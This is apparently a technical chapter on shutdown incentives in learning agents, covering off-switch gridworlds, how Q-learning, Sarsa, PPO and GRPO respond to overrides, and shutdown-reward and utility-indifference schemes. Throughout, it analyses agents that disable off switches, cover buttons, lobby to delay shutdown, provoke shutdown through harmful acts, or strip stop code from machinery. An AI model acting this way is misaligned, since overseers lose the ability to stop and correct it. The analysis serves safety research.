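The warehouse floor is a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time and must go through a narrow corridor to reach a goal. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of interrupting an agent that enters it. If interrupted, the agent stays there until the episode ends. A button elsewhere on the floor disables the interruption, but reaching it takes a detour. The agent receives a reward of -1 for each step and +50 for reaching the goal. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 100 steps, and everything then returns to its starting position.

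Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, gives the lengths of the two routes. The direct one takes 8 steps, so an agent that gets through earns 50 − 8 = 42. The route by way of the button takes 12 steps and earns 38. An agent that freezes in the corridor pays 1 for each of the 100 steps and ends with −100. If p is the chance of an interruption, the direct route is worth on average

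42(1 − p) − 100p = 42 − 142p

The direct route's expected return falls below 38 once p exceeds 4/142, or about 2.8%. At 50% it is −29, so an agent that maximizes reward should press the button. Leike and colleagues' agents discounted by 0.99 per step, which raises the threshold to about 5%. A longer freeze lowers the threshold. With 1,000-step episodes and no discounting, it would be about 0.4%.

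The designers want the agent to take the direct route anyway, so they score it with a performance function that it never sees. In episodes without an interruption, this function equals the reward, so ignoring the button scores 42 and pressing it scores 38. Leike and colleagues call the function an imperfect approximation of safe interruptibility. An agent that knew in advance which episodes would bring an interruption could press the button only in those and still get a perfect score.

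### What A2C and Rainbow learned

Leike and colleagues trained two well-known agents, A2C and Rainbow. A2C is an actor-critic method, in which the actor chooses actions, the critic predicts the return from each state, and an action becomes more likely when it turns out better than the critic predicted. Rainbow is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, plus several refinements. The researchers trained each agent for 1 million steps from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable.

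A2C learned to take the detour and disable the switch. Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as the theorems predict for Q-learning. The filter may have removed some A2C runs that left the switch alone, because those runs would have earned little reward. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what A2C does when it learns well than of how often it disables the switch.

Rainbow's good behavior depended on a small code change by Leike and colleagues, which made it learn from the action it executed instead of the action it proposed. When the agent is interrupted, it tries to go left along the corridor but is made to go up, into a wall. If Rainbow learned from "left", each interrupted episode could supply more than ninety examples of "left" failing, while an uninterrupted episode would supply one success. The corridor would then look like a dead end, and the button would look useful. When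 Rainbow learns from "up", it attributes the failures to going up, which really does lead nowhere, and its estimate for going left stays correct.

A second gridworld tests whether an agent avoids damaging itself. A flask of whisky lies on the straight path to a gold coin worth 50. Drinking it earns 5, but from then on the agent acts at random 90% of the time. Walking around the flask takes 6 steps and earns 50 − 6 = 44. The straight path takes 4 steps, so an agent that could still walk straight after drinking would earn 50 + 5 − 4 = 51. In practice, the random moves add steps, and the language models that drank in Gallego's experiments earned about 1. Rainbow drank the whisky. When Leike and colleagues replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's, it walked around the flask.

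They also turned off multi-step returns, one of Rainbow's usual refinements. One-step Q-learning uses one observed reward and estimates the rest. A multi-step method adds up several observed rewards before estimating the rest, which usually speeds up learning. But the later rewards depend on what the agent actually did, including anything an override made it do.

In the two-state world from the previous section, action a in state 1 earns 1 and leads to state 2, where an override forces an action that earns nothing. With γ = 0.5, one-step Q-learning's evidence for a was 2, the correct value without overrides. The two-step version's evidence is 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, the same as Sarsa's. If the override happens half the time, the agent therefore starts to avoid state 2, as Sarsa did. Leike and colleagues saw the same effect when Rainbow, using three-step returns, quickly learned to avoid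 the whisky. The published version of Rainbow also uses multi-step returns, so it may disable the off switch.

### Four objectives that overrides pull apart

These results depend on the objective that each algorithm converges to, meaning the equation its final values satisfy or the quantity its final policy maximizes. Leike and colleagues had attributed them to the difference between off-policy methods, such as Q-learning, and on-policy methods, such as Sarsa and A2C, but Langlois and Everitt showed that this explanation is wrong.

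The modified-action MDP adds to the standard model a function P(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. Without overrides, this equals the probability that π gives to a, but overrides can change it to any other value. Because the function takes the whole policy as an input, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's network before letting it act, worn motors, and errors from compressing a network.

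In an ordinary MDP, the usual definitions of the best policy are equivalent. Langlois and Everitt proved what happens to four of them when something modifies the agent's actions.

The first is reward maximization, which means finding the policy that collects the most reward with the overrides in place. Evolution strategies, a form of the policy search described in the previous section, work this way. By Proposition 1, the solutions are the best policies for the world with its overrides.

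The second is Bellman optimality, the equation behind Q-learning:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′)]

Here R is the reward, s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. The function P does not appear in this equation, so the equation's solution cannot depend on the overrides. This is the whole proof of Proposition 2, that the resulting policy is the best one for a world without overrides.

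The other two objectives replace the maximum with the value of a particular next action. If the algorithm draws that action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, it learns what Langlois and Everitt call the virtual policy value. In this case P is again absent, and Proposition 3 gives the same result as for Q-learning. If the algorithm uses the action that the agent executes, as ordinary Sarsa does, it learns the empirical policy value, which by Proposition 4 is the true value for an agent that will face overrides from the next step on.

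An agent can avoid overrides by changing its surroundings, for instance by disabling a switch or hiding from a supervisor, or by changing its own policy so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. A reward maximizer has an incentive to do both. Sarsa has an incentive only to change its surroundings, because its equation includes the effect of later overrides but not the possibility that the current action will be overridden. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa have no incentive to do either.

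Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. In Langlois and Everitt's example, action 1 earns 2, action 2 earns −2, and action 3 earns 1 and allows another choice. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2 only if the policy is certain to choose action 3. With γ = 0.9, if the policy always chooses action 3, that action is worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the learner should switch to action 1. If the policy is any less certain to choose action 3, the action is worth at least 2.8, so the learner should always choose it. No policy is consistent with its own action values, and a continual learner whose supervisor reacts to its policy could keep switching between policies indefinitely.

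Propositions 2 and 3 describe an algorithm's learning target, and they hold even when some mistakes are permanent. The theorems that the algorithm reaches this target have further requirements, including an exact table and infinitely many visits to every state and action. Random exploration does not guarantee those visits, because overrides can cancel the random actions too. The gridworld resets every 100 steps, which makes the visits easy. A continual learner has no episodes, so if it froze in the corridor permanently, it would have no second visit to learn from.

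### Why the agent that accepts the switch drinks the whisky

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on slightly simplified versions of both gridworlds. The final policies agreed across ten runs of each algorithm.

| Algorithm | Type | Objective | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Off-policy | Bellman optimality | No | Yes |
| Safe Sarsa | On-policy | Virtual policy value | No | Yes |
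| Sarsa | On-policy | Empirical policy value | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | On-policy | Reward maximization | Yes | No |

Safe Sarsa is on-policy but behaves exactly like Q-learning, which is the clearest evidence against the earlier explanation. In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent before letting it act, and only the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation while exploiting the real task.

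No algorithm in the table behaves correctly in both gridworlds. Whisky and an off switch both replace the actions an agent chooses, and Q-learning's value estimates leave out this replacement. It values drinking at 51, against 44 for not drinking, as if the agent would still walk straight to the coin afterwards, and it values the corridor as if nobody would ever stop the agent there.

Designers can make a Q-learning agent leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky by choosing which action it records. The agent records the executed action when a person overrides it, so it treats the override as temporary. When the whisky changes its action, it records the action it chose, so it treats the drunkenness as part of the world. This works only if the effect depends on what the agent chooses in that state, and not on its policy as a whole.

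In a simulator, the designer knows the cause of every modified action, but a greenhouse robot's logging software may not distinguish a worker holding the robot's arm from a jammed joint. The robot won't learn to avoid jams that are logged as human interruptions, and it will learn to avoid people if their interruptions are logged as jams. Over years of operation, it will also encounter causes that nobody classified in advance.

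### The methods behind today's large agents

Few large agents use plain Q-learning. Many use policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly by making an action more likely when the return after it is higher than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used of these methods, also limits how much each update changes the policy.

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) derives how overrides affect such methods. When a supervisor takes over a step completely, that step contributes nothing to the policy's update. The policy can still learn to avoid overrides, because the return after a step it controlled is reduced by any reward lost to later overrides.

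In the greenhouse, suppose again that a worker makes the robot stand still in one step out of five while its button is exposed. With γ = 0.9, a robot that picks whenever it can has an expected return of 0.8 × 10 = 8. When it is free to act, picking brings 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2 and covering the button brings 9. (The previous section's 8.90 for picking was for a robot that covers the button at its next opportunity.) Picking brings less than covering because of the steps in which the worker stops the robot, so the method makes covering more likely even though those steps produce no update.

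A2C, a policy-gradient method, did the equivalent in the warehouse. PPO would probably do the same, judging by its update rule, and this inference is strong when overrides depend only on the situation. Less is known about overrides that depend on the policy. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, in a small task where the actions executed most often were those the policy made unlikely. REINFORCE collected less reward than any of the other four algorithms, and they left a full account of its behavior to future work.

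A designer could try to repair PPO by training its critic only on steps the robot controlled. The critic would then value the greenhouse at 10 whether or not the button is covered. If only one step counted, picking would score 1 + 9 − 10 = 0 and covering would score 0 + 9 − 10 = −1, so the robot would leave the button uncovered. But PPO usually adds the scores of later steps, each weighted by a further factor of γλ, where λ is often 0.95. While the button is exposed, each later step has a one in five chance of being idle, which scores −1. These steps add −0.2 × (0.855 + 0.855² + …) = −1.18 to picking and nothing to covering. Picking then totals −1.18 and covering −1, so the robot still learns to cover the button, for the same reason that multi-step returns spoil Q-learning.

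Other actor-critic methods probably behave differently, so knowing that an agent is actor-critic isn't enough to predict how it will treat its off switch. Soft actor-critic, which is common in robotics, trains its critic on stored data and draws the next action in each update from the current policy. This update uses the virtual policy value. If the agent also records executed actions and uses one-step returns, Proposition 3 suggests that it ignores overrides.

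Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. It samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that earned more reward than the others. Since it scores whole attempts by the reward they collected, it should favor pressing the button once some attempts include it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO to train models of up to 14 billion parameters on four other gridworlds. The models often settled on the first strategy that earned reward and never tried a better one, even when the prompt encouraged exploration. A model that began by walking straight to the goal might therefore never discover what the button does, but an agent that keeps exploring for years still could.

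Language models not trained in the warehouse give mixed results there. Çağatan and Zhao's highest scorer, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, came close to a perfect safety score, but it had misidentified the interruption cell as an object to collect and interpreted being frozen as having picked the object up. In Gallego's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a plan, saw the results and revised its written strategy. When it saw only the reward, it kept taking the 12-step route through the button. When it also received a warning for stepping on the button, it switched to the direct route after a round or two, and its written strategy described the button as a hazard. Whoever set up the warning had to know beforehand which cell should trigger it.

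Agents that plan with a learned model could either ignore overrides or work around them. If the model predicts what follows from executed actions, and the planner assumes that it will execute whatever it chooses, the planner solves the Bellman optimality equation and ignores overrides. If the model predicts what follows from chosen actions, the planner works around overrides. The previous section explained why a model that keeps improving tends towards this second kind. Oak Lab's proposed agent would plan with a learned model.

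| Method | Likely response to overrides | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning or Safe Sarsa with a table | Ignores them | Proved and tested |
| Rainbow with one-step returns and executed actions | Ignores them | Tested in one gridworld |
| Rainbow with multi-step returns | Avoids them | Tested with whisky, inferred for the switch |
| Sarsa with a table | Avoids them | Proved and tested |
| Evolution strategies | Avoid them | Proved for the objective, tested |
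| A2C | Avoids them | Tested in one gridworld |
| PPO | Avoids them | Inferred |
| GRPO | Avoids them if it finds out how | Inferred |
| Soft actor-critic | Ignores them | Inferred |
| Planning with a learned model | Depends on what the model predicts | Inferred |

Even the results in the rows marked "tested" come from tiny environments that restart constantly. Still, the overall pattern is unfavorable. The methods whose learning is most likely to be unaffected by overrides use the least of the reward an agent actually collects, and developers often use more of it to speed up learning.

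### A drone that knows when someone has taken over

Some engineers deliberately make a learner aware of overrides. Conrad and colleagues did this with the simulated drone from the previous section, which they trained with PPO. To show that the drone's memory contributed to collisions after an override, they copied an interrupted drone's memory into an identical drone that had flown without interruption. The second drone then collided more often, although its position and surroundings hadn't changed. Erasing the memory when the drone regained control made matters worse, because the drone also lost track of the surrounding traffic.

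The three redesigned networks receive a signal that an override has just happened, along with the action the drone had proposed. During training, the share of flights with an override rose from zero to half. The actor did not learn from the overridden steps, but the critic learned from every step. With the best design, 69% fewer missions failed because of an override. When a human operator took over, such failures occurred in about 65% of flights with the standard network and 21% to 25% with the new ones.

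The study did not test whether the drone avoids overrides, and its training gave the drone almost no opportunity to learn to. The computer chose the time of each override at random, so the drone could make one less likely only by finishing sooner. Real safety systems respond to what a drone does. In one of the study's later tests, a supervisor took over whenever another aircraft came within 2 meters, and with the standard network this turned a successful mission into a failure in about 47% of paired flights. A drone that kept learning under such a supervisor would have a strong incentive to avoid triggering it, because its critic would register the lost reward. The drone might learn to keep a safe distance, as intended, or to prevent the supervisor from detecting other aircraft.

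### Continuing the episode in simulation

A designer can change the learning algorithm's inputs instead of the algorithm itself. *Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) proposes a stop button that halts the robot's body and connects its learning software to a simulated copy of the world. The software keeps working and earning reward there while a person moves the body wherever it needs to go. The data therefore show no lost reward, so in principle even a reward maximizer has no incentive to avoid being stopped.

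One experiment used Q-learning in a gridworld where the agent earns 10 for each step in one cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the best possible total is 9,967. A simulated person pressed the button about 50 times per episode, and each press moved the agent away from the rewarding cell. An agent that had finished training before the presses began did nothing about them and earned 5,655. An agent that was still learning learned to disable the button and earned 9,945. Q-learning's usual protection failed because the agent recorded the person's moves as part of the world. When the agent was switched into a simulation during each interruption, it left the button alone and recorded the full 9,967, although its body spent 263 steps away from the cell or returning to it.

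Handing control back is the difficult part, because an agent that suddenly finds itself far from its work loses reward on the way back and can learn to associate that loss with the button. Riedl and Harrison therefore make a temporary copy of the agent that doesn't learn. The copy moves the body back to a place that gives the highest reward the agent has ever received, while the original stays in the simulation. The original then regains control of the body. Without this procedure, the agent's total reward fell to 9,758, less than it could have earned by disabling the button. The agent didn't learn to disable the button in 10,000 episodes. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button by one cell and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, the agent disabled it every time without the procedure, but did not disable it with the full procedure.

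Riedl and Harrison offer no proof, and their method requires a simulation that the agent can't distinguish from reality. The agent may learn to avoid the button if the task is harder in the simulation, or to press it if the task is easier there. An agent that can inspect and change its own code could disable the method. A greenhouse also changes during an interruption. If a worker picks the ripe tomatoes while the robot's software is picking simulated ones, the robot returns to bare plants, and a learner with a good model could connect such surprises with the worker's visits. If Sutton and Javed are right that the world is too complex to simulate, the method is least suited to the agents they want to build. An agent that learns entirely in a simulator, as Silver's are meant to, hardly needs the method, because an engineer can pause the agent and its world together without the agent losing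 any reward.

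## What reward to give for being shut down

Riedl and Harrison's simulation keeps an agent from noticing that a stop has cost it reward. A designer could instead let the agent notice and make up the loss. Suppose that the greenhouse robot receives a single payment S when a worker switches it off for good, and nothing afterwards. As in the first section, picking earns 1 a step, and each step with the button exposed has a one in ten chance of ending in a press. The return V from always picking then satisfies

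V = 1 + γ(0.9V + 0.1S)

With γ = 0.9 and no reward for being shut down, the value of picking, V, is 5.26, while the value of covering the button is 9. The two are equal when the shutdown reward, S, reaches 7.89. Too large a reward gives the robot a reason to seek shutdown. If it can spend one step waving at a worker, who then presses the button, waving becomes better than picking once S exceeds 12.35.

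| Discount factor γ | Value of picking forever | Robot covers the button if S is below | Robot waves for a press if S is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7.89 | 12.35 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 98.9 | 112.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 999.0 | 1,112 |

The robot leaves the button alone only when the shutdown reward S is close to the value of continuing. S can differ somewhat from that value because covering the button and waving each take a step, but a long horizon leaves little room for S to be lower. With γ = 0.99, the robot covers its button if S is 98 instead of 100. Researchers have analyzed three settings for S: zero, more than the value of continuing, and exactly that value.

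### Paying nothing

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI and a related ideal agent that knows the true world from the start. In these models, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, after which the agent observes nothing and never acts again. They proved that a reward-maximizing agent treats death exactly like a state it can never leave, with a reward of 0 at every step. The reward for shutdown is therefore zero unless the designer chooses another value.

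If shutdown gives a reward of zero, whether the agent seeks or avoids it depends on its other rewards. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of +0.1 makes continuing worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, and a steady reward of −0.1 makes it worht −10. The agent avoids shutdown in the first case and seeks it in the second. Martin and colleagues proved both results for an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are never negative and some other action would bring it a positive reward, it avoids an action that means certain death. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

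This is odd because adding a constant to every reward usually doesn't change an agent's choices. Here it does, because the agent stops receiving the constant once it is shut down. Suppose the greenhouse owner starts charging the robot 1.1 a step for electricity, so that each step of picking nets −0.1. The robot still ranks the aisles as before, but it now has a reason to press the shutdown button instead of a reason to cover it.

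Most real rewards are sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so whether an agent avoids or seeks a shutdown that gives zero reward depends on the sign of the return it expects from continuing. A robot that gets positive rewards in summer and negative rewards in winter might cover its shutdown button in May and look for someone to press it in November. Some learning algorithms subtract a running average from every reward to keep their estimates stable, which makes such reversals more likely. An average reward then counts as zero, so shutdown looks attractive whenever the agent expects to do worse than usual.

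Martin and colleagues also found that surviving makes AIXI more confident that nothing can kill it, even when something can. It can't observe its own death, so all its evidence comes from steps it survived. Suppose a robot initially gives even odds to two hypotheses, one with a 10% risk of shutdown at each step and one with no risk. After 20 steps without a shutdown, it gives the risky hypothesis a probability of only 11%. The shutdown button would gradually matter less to such an agent's decisions. But a continual learner usually has other evidence, because it sees workers stop other machines or engineers restart it with its memory intact. AIXI also becomes confident only about the safety of things it does. If it never walks off a cliff, it can go on believing that the fall would kill it. Similarly, a robot that covered its button on the first day would never gather evidence that the button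 was harmless.

### Paying a bonus

Martin and colleagues suggested that negative rewards could act as a tripwire, because an agent would destroy itself as soon as it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) extended this idea by proposing to give an agent shutdown as its only final goal, blocked by obstacles that people remove in exchange for work. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The agent does the work as long as it can't break the lock. If it learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off, so it never uses the skill against people.

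Suppose, for example, that the greenhouse robot's γ is 0.9, shutdown gives a bonus of 20, and the owner promises to switch the robot off after ten steps of picking. The tomatoes are worth about 6.5 and the delayed bonus is worth 0.9¹⁰ × 20, or about 7.0, so working is worth about 13.5. Breaking into the safe gives no reward until the lock opens. If breaking in takes four steps, it is worth 0.9⁴ × 20, or about 13.1, and the robot picks tomatoes. If the robot learns to do it in three, it is worth about 14.6, and the robot breaks in and shuts down.

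Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, that the same goal works for any job, and that it gives an agent less reason to go to extremes. An agent with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can go on counting them forever, in case it has miscounted. An agent with the goal of shutting down knows it hasn't succeeded as long as it can still think about the question, and once it has shut down, it can't do anything more.

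*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a more detailed arrangement, with one sandbox inside another and the shutdown button between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, with an exit for every capability that worries its designers. For example, a single visit to a certain web page could open an exit, which would catch an agent that had gained access to the web. Puzzles about what other people are thinking could catch an agent that was learning to manipulate them, provided the puzzles are easier than manipulation.

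Conitzer states an informal theorem that people following this plan will never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that for every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox. It also assumes that people test an agent between these two levels before building a stronger one, that this agent escapes and presses the button at once, and that people then stop building stronger agents. Conitzer calls these assumptions "rather strong". They are even harder to satisfy with a continual learner, which doesn't come in separate versions that people can test in turn and could go from harmless to dangerous while in use.

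The best-known objection is that the agent may misbehave to get itself switched off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) warned in *Corrigibility* that an agent with too large a reward for shutdown might deliberately do harm to convince its programmers to press the button. In the greenhouse, suppose a worker switches the robot off two steps after it starts tearing up seedlings. Tearing up seedlings is then worth 0.9² × 20 = 16.2, more than either honest work or breaking into the safe.

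Goldstein and Robinson reply that such a failure ends with the agent off, so its designers can correct the arrangement and try again. They suggest shutting down misbehaving agents slowly, leaving them with too little computing power to do anything but wait. In the greenhouse, two extra steps of waiting would reduce the value of tearing up seedlings to 13.1, and the robot would go back to picking. Their reply is convincing for an agent in a laboratory but much less so for one that runs a greenhouse, because the designers would have to recognize every kind of misbehavior as it happened and would learn about each new kind from real damage.

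An agent trying to shut itself down can also do damage without meaning to influence anyone. Conitzer mentions agents that blow up the world to make sure they are destroyed, launch other AI systems to check that the shutdown worked, or delay pressing the button while they rearrange their surroundings to make success more likely. Goldstein and Robinson add that an agent that regarded its copies as part of itself might try to destroy them too.

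Another problem is that the agent may find the exit only after working well for years, when people may have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends exits where "either you get it right away or you never will". That is reasonable advice for a system with fixed abilities, but a continual learner may later find it easy to solve a puzzle that it can't solve now.

Its operators could also turn it back on. Conitzer fears that they would strengthen the inner sandbox a little after each shutdown, until the agent was dangerous before it could get out. If the agent learns continually, they would have to either restart it with its memory, including how it got out, or erase years of learning. Goldstein and Robinson propose training the agent with a button that gives a large reward each time it is pressed, but the agent can learn this by trial only if someone keeps restarting it. It may then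 learn that shutdown is temporary. If engineers restart the greenhouse robot one step after every shutdown, breaking into the safe repeatedly is worth 42, compared with 14.6 for doing it once, so the robot would have an incentive to make sure that someone restarts it. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that training could produce an agent that tries to shut down as many times as possible, and that an agent seeking only temporary shutdown might set up defenses to protect itself while it is off.

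### Paying exactly what continuing is worth

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. If the explosion would lower the AI's utility, the AI has a reason to seize the detonator first. Otherwise, seizing it only adds a step that could go wrong.

Armstrong's method lets a chance event, ideally a quantum measurement, decide whether the explosives go off. For each history up to that event, let U₁ be the average utility of the futures in which they go off and U₀ the average of those in which they don't. The designer subtracts U₁ from the utility of each future with an explosion and adds U₀. Both kinds of future then have the same average utility, so the AI gains nothing by changing the odds. The designer must be able to edit the AI's utility function but doesn't need to understand it.

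Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them, applied this idea to a shutdown button that people press when they choose. They listed five desiderata for the utility function of an agent with such a button:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
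4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal task.

In their model, the agent takes an action a, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and then acts once more. U_N is the utility function for its normal task, and U_S is one that rewards shutting down properly. The combined function is

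U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Here E is the expected value. The first part of f gives the agent the value it would expect if nobody pressed the button, and the second part cancels any value the shutdown itself has. By the time someone presses the button, the agent can no longer change f, so it does what U_S rewards and shuts down.

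Suppose the greenhouse robot expects 10 from an undisturbed run if it leaves the button exposed and 9 if it spends a step covering it. The button has a 40% chance of being pressed if exposed and none if covered, and shutting down properly is worth 3. Without f, leaving the button exposed is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2, so the robot covers it. Setting f to 10 − 3 = 7 raises the value of a press to 10. Leaving the button exposed is then worth 10 whatever the chance of a press, and covering it is worth only 9, so the robot leaves it exposed. Soares and colleagues proved in general that the agent won't sacrifice any value on its normal task, however little, to make a press more or less likely.

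### What compensation fails to prevent

Under utility indifference, the reward for being shut down equals the utility the agent expects from continuing. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that this rewards the agent for manipulating its own beliefs so that it expects high utility just before shutdown. If continuing is really worth 10 but the agent has come to expect 15, it receives 15 for being shut down, 5 more than it would have got by continuing. The next section describes a construction by Hudson that avoids this problem.

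A learner can overestimate values without any self-deception. Q-learning, for instance, values a state by the highest estimate among its actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, but errors in learning make each estimate either 9 or 11, independently and with equal chances. The higher estimate then averages 10.5, so a shutdown reward based on it is half a point too high on average. As explained in the section on the 2016 theorems, a continual learner's estimates never stop fluctuating, so the excess would persist. Experience may not correct it either. If workers always press the button when the robot reaches the far aisle, the robot never finds out how much reward it would have earned by continuing.

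Soares and colleagues found another failure, in which the agent arranges for the button to be pressed after bad outcomes to collect compensation. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected utility is 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the agent receives that amount as compensation when the coin lands tails. Because it now gets 10 either way, it builds the arm, which violates the third desideratum. An agent without access to its button might instead plan to do something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people press the button.

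The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose a wire comes loose in the greenhouse and fixing it takes a step. The robot expects a reward of 9 if it fixes the wire and 10 if it doesn't, so it leaves the wire alone. For the same reason, it won't spend effort telling people what they need to know to decide whether to press the button. Hudson notes that *Human Control* (2023) separately requires the agent to keep people informed in this way.

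The same reasoning applies to anything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site. Suppose making the machinery obey shutdown commands would take effort worth 0.01, and unstoppable machinery would lower the value of shutting down from 3 to −1,000. The agent still leaves out the shutdown code, because f rises from 7 to 1,010 and cancels the loss exactly. Soares and colleagues considered this problem the hardest to fix, because the method works by canceling losses. They report that a version Armstrong published in 2015 avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it accepts bad gambles.

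Compensation can also fail because it is calculated too late. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version in which shutdown gives the agent the future reward it expects once it has reached the situation where people press the button. The agent may still gain by avoiding that situation. Suppose a worker leads the greenhouse robot to a shed two steps from the tomatoes and switches it off there. The robot receives the value of continuing from the shed, 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, but it would have had 10 if it had stayed in its aisle, so it has a reason to avoid the worker. The alternative is to give the agent the reward it would have expected if it had avoided shutdown altogether.

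### Holtman's repair

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calculates the payment at the moment of the press, from the situation x at that moment:

payment = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

V_N(x) is the return an agent could still collect from x under the normal reward, and V_S(x) is the return it could collect under the shutdown reward. Counting only the return still available from x removes the incentive to press the button in response to bad news. If the coin has already landed tails, V_N reflects that, so pressing the button doesn't bring back the lost 10.

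Holtman tested the formula in a simulated car factory. The agent gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that changes the reward for petrol cars to −2. They will press it at the end of the sixth step unless the agent lobbies them, which means building nine cars in that step instead of ten. Without a correction, an agent that could delay the press by five steps at a time lobbied every fifth step, and people never pressed the button. When the reward for electric cars rose to 2 after the press, the agent didn't lobby. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. With Holtman's formula, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and then switched to electric ones, even when lobbying would have been very effective.

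In another test, the agent was offered a bet, along with an arm that would press the button if the agent lost. With a formula based on that of Soares and colleagues, the agent took the bet at every chance of winning that Holtman tried, from 30% to 70%. With Holtman's formula, it never took a bet with worse than even odds.

Holtman's formula alone doesn't make the agent look after equipment it will need only after a button press. The simulated agent let its electric production line fail because saving it would have meant making one fewer petrol car. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which an agent with the shutdown reward could no longer achieve a minimum return. With this penalty, the agent saved the line. It also built a second factory with a controller that obeyed stop signals, whereas without the penalty it had been indifferent between that controller and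 one that couldn't be stopped. Even with the penalty, the agent has no reason to make a controller stoppable if that controller builds only petrol engines, because the reward counts only finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents would usually try to keep control of their helpers anyway.

Holtman argues that Soares and colleagues reached their pessimistic conclusion about successors partly because they modeled the agent's utility function as something outside the world that nothing could alter. If the function is stored in the agent's hardware, the agent has a reason to protect it, including the part that takes effect after a shutdown button press.

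Holtman's proof that the agent accepts the button makes several assumptions. One is that the agent can always preserve its reward function without losing reward. In Holtman's simulation, the agent deleted its correction term when offered six extra petrol cars for doing so, and then lobbied to delay the button press. With a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function, the agent needed an offer of just over 5,000 cars to delete the term. The proof also assumes that pressing or disabling the button loses the agent some reward. Otherwise, the agent would be indifferent between doing so and leaving the button alone.

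The original proof also assumes that the world responds the same way whichever reward function the agent is running. Without this assumption, the agent gains by building a device that sabotages electric car production when it detects the shutdown reward. The sabotage lowers V_S, which Holtman's formula subtracts, so it raises the agent's compensation. A revised formula does not need this assumption. Neither formula compensates the greenhouse robot for what it loses on its way to the shed, because both count only what happens from the button press onward.

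Holtman extends the result to agents that are still learning how the world works, provided that their predictions are consistent at any moment. But these agents plan perfectly with whatever model they have. A continual learner with a neural network would only approximate V_N and V_S, and an error in either would make the compensating reward wrong. V_S is especially hard to learn because the agent never receives the shutdown reward until the button is first pressed. Before then, an agent that learns without a model would have no data for estimating V_S.

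### Agents that maximize average reward

Holtman's agent discounts later rewards. For tasks without end, designers often use the average reward per step instead, which is the value that (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)/N approaches as the number of steps N grows. This makes a one-time payment for shutdown worthless. Suppose that an agent earns an average of g for T steps and then shuts down with a payment of S. After N steps, its average is

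(gT + S)/N

which approaches 0 as N grows, however large S is. If the greenhouse robot earns 1 a step for a thousand steps and then receives a million for shutting down, its average over the first billion steps is only 0.001.

For an average-reward agent, even a tiny risk of shutdown justifies covering the button. If the chance of a press is one in a million at each step, someone will eventually press it, so a robot that always picks gets a long-run average reward of 0. Covering the button first gives an average of 1. The robot in the first section left its button alone when its discount factor was low enough, but an average-reward agent has no discount factor.

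To compensate such an agent, the designer must credit it with a reward at every step after shutdown. If this reward is c, the average after a shutdown approaches c, so the agent is indifferent only if c equals g, the average reward it would get by continuing. Discounting leads to the same answer. Continuing forever at g per step is worth g/(1 − γ), so the required lump sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but the same amount spread evenly over all later steps is always g per step. The machine doesn't have to receive these rewards while it is off. The learning software only has to calculate its values as if the machine would keep receiving g.

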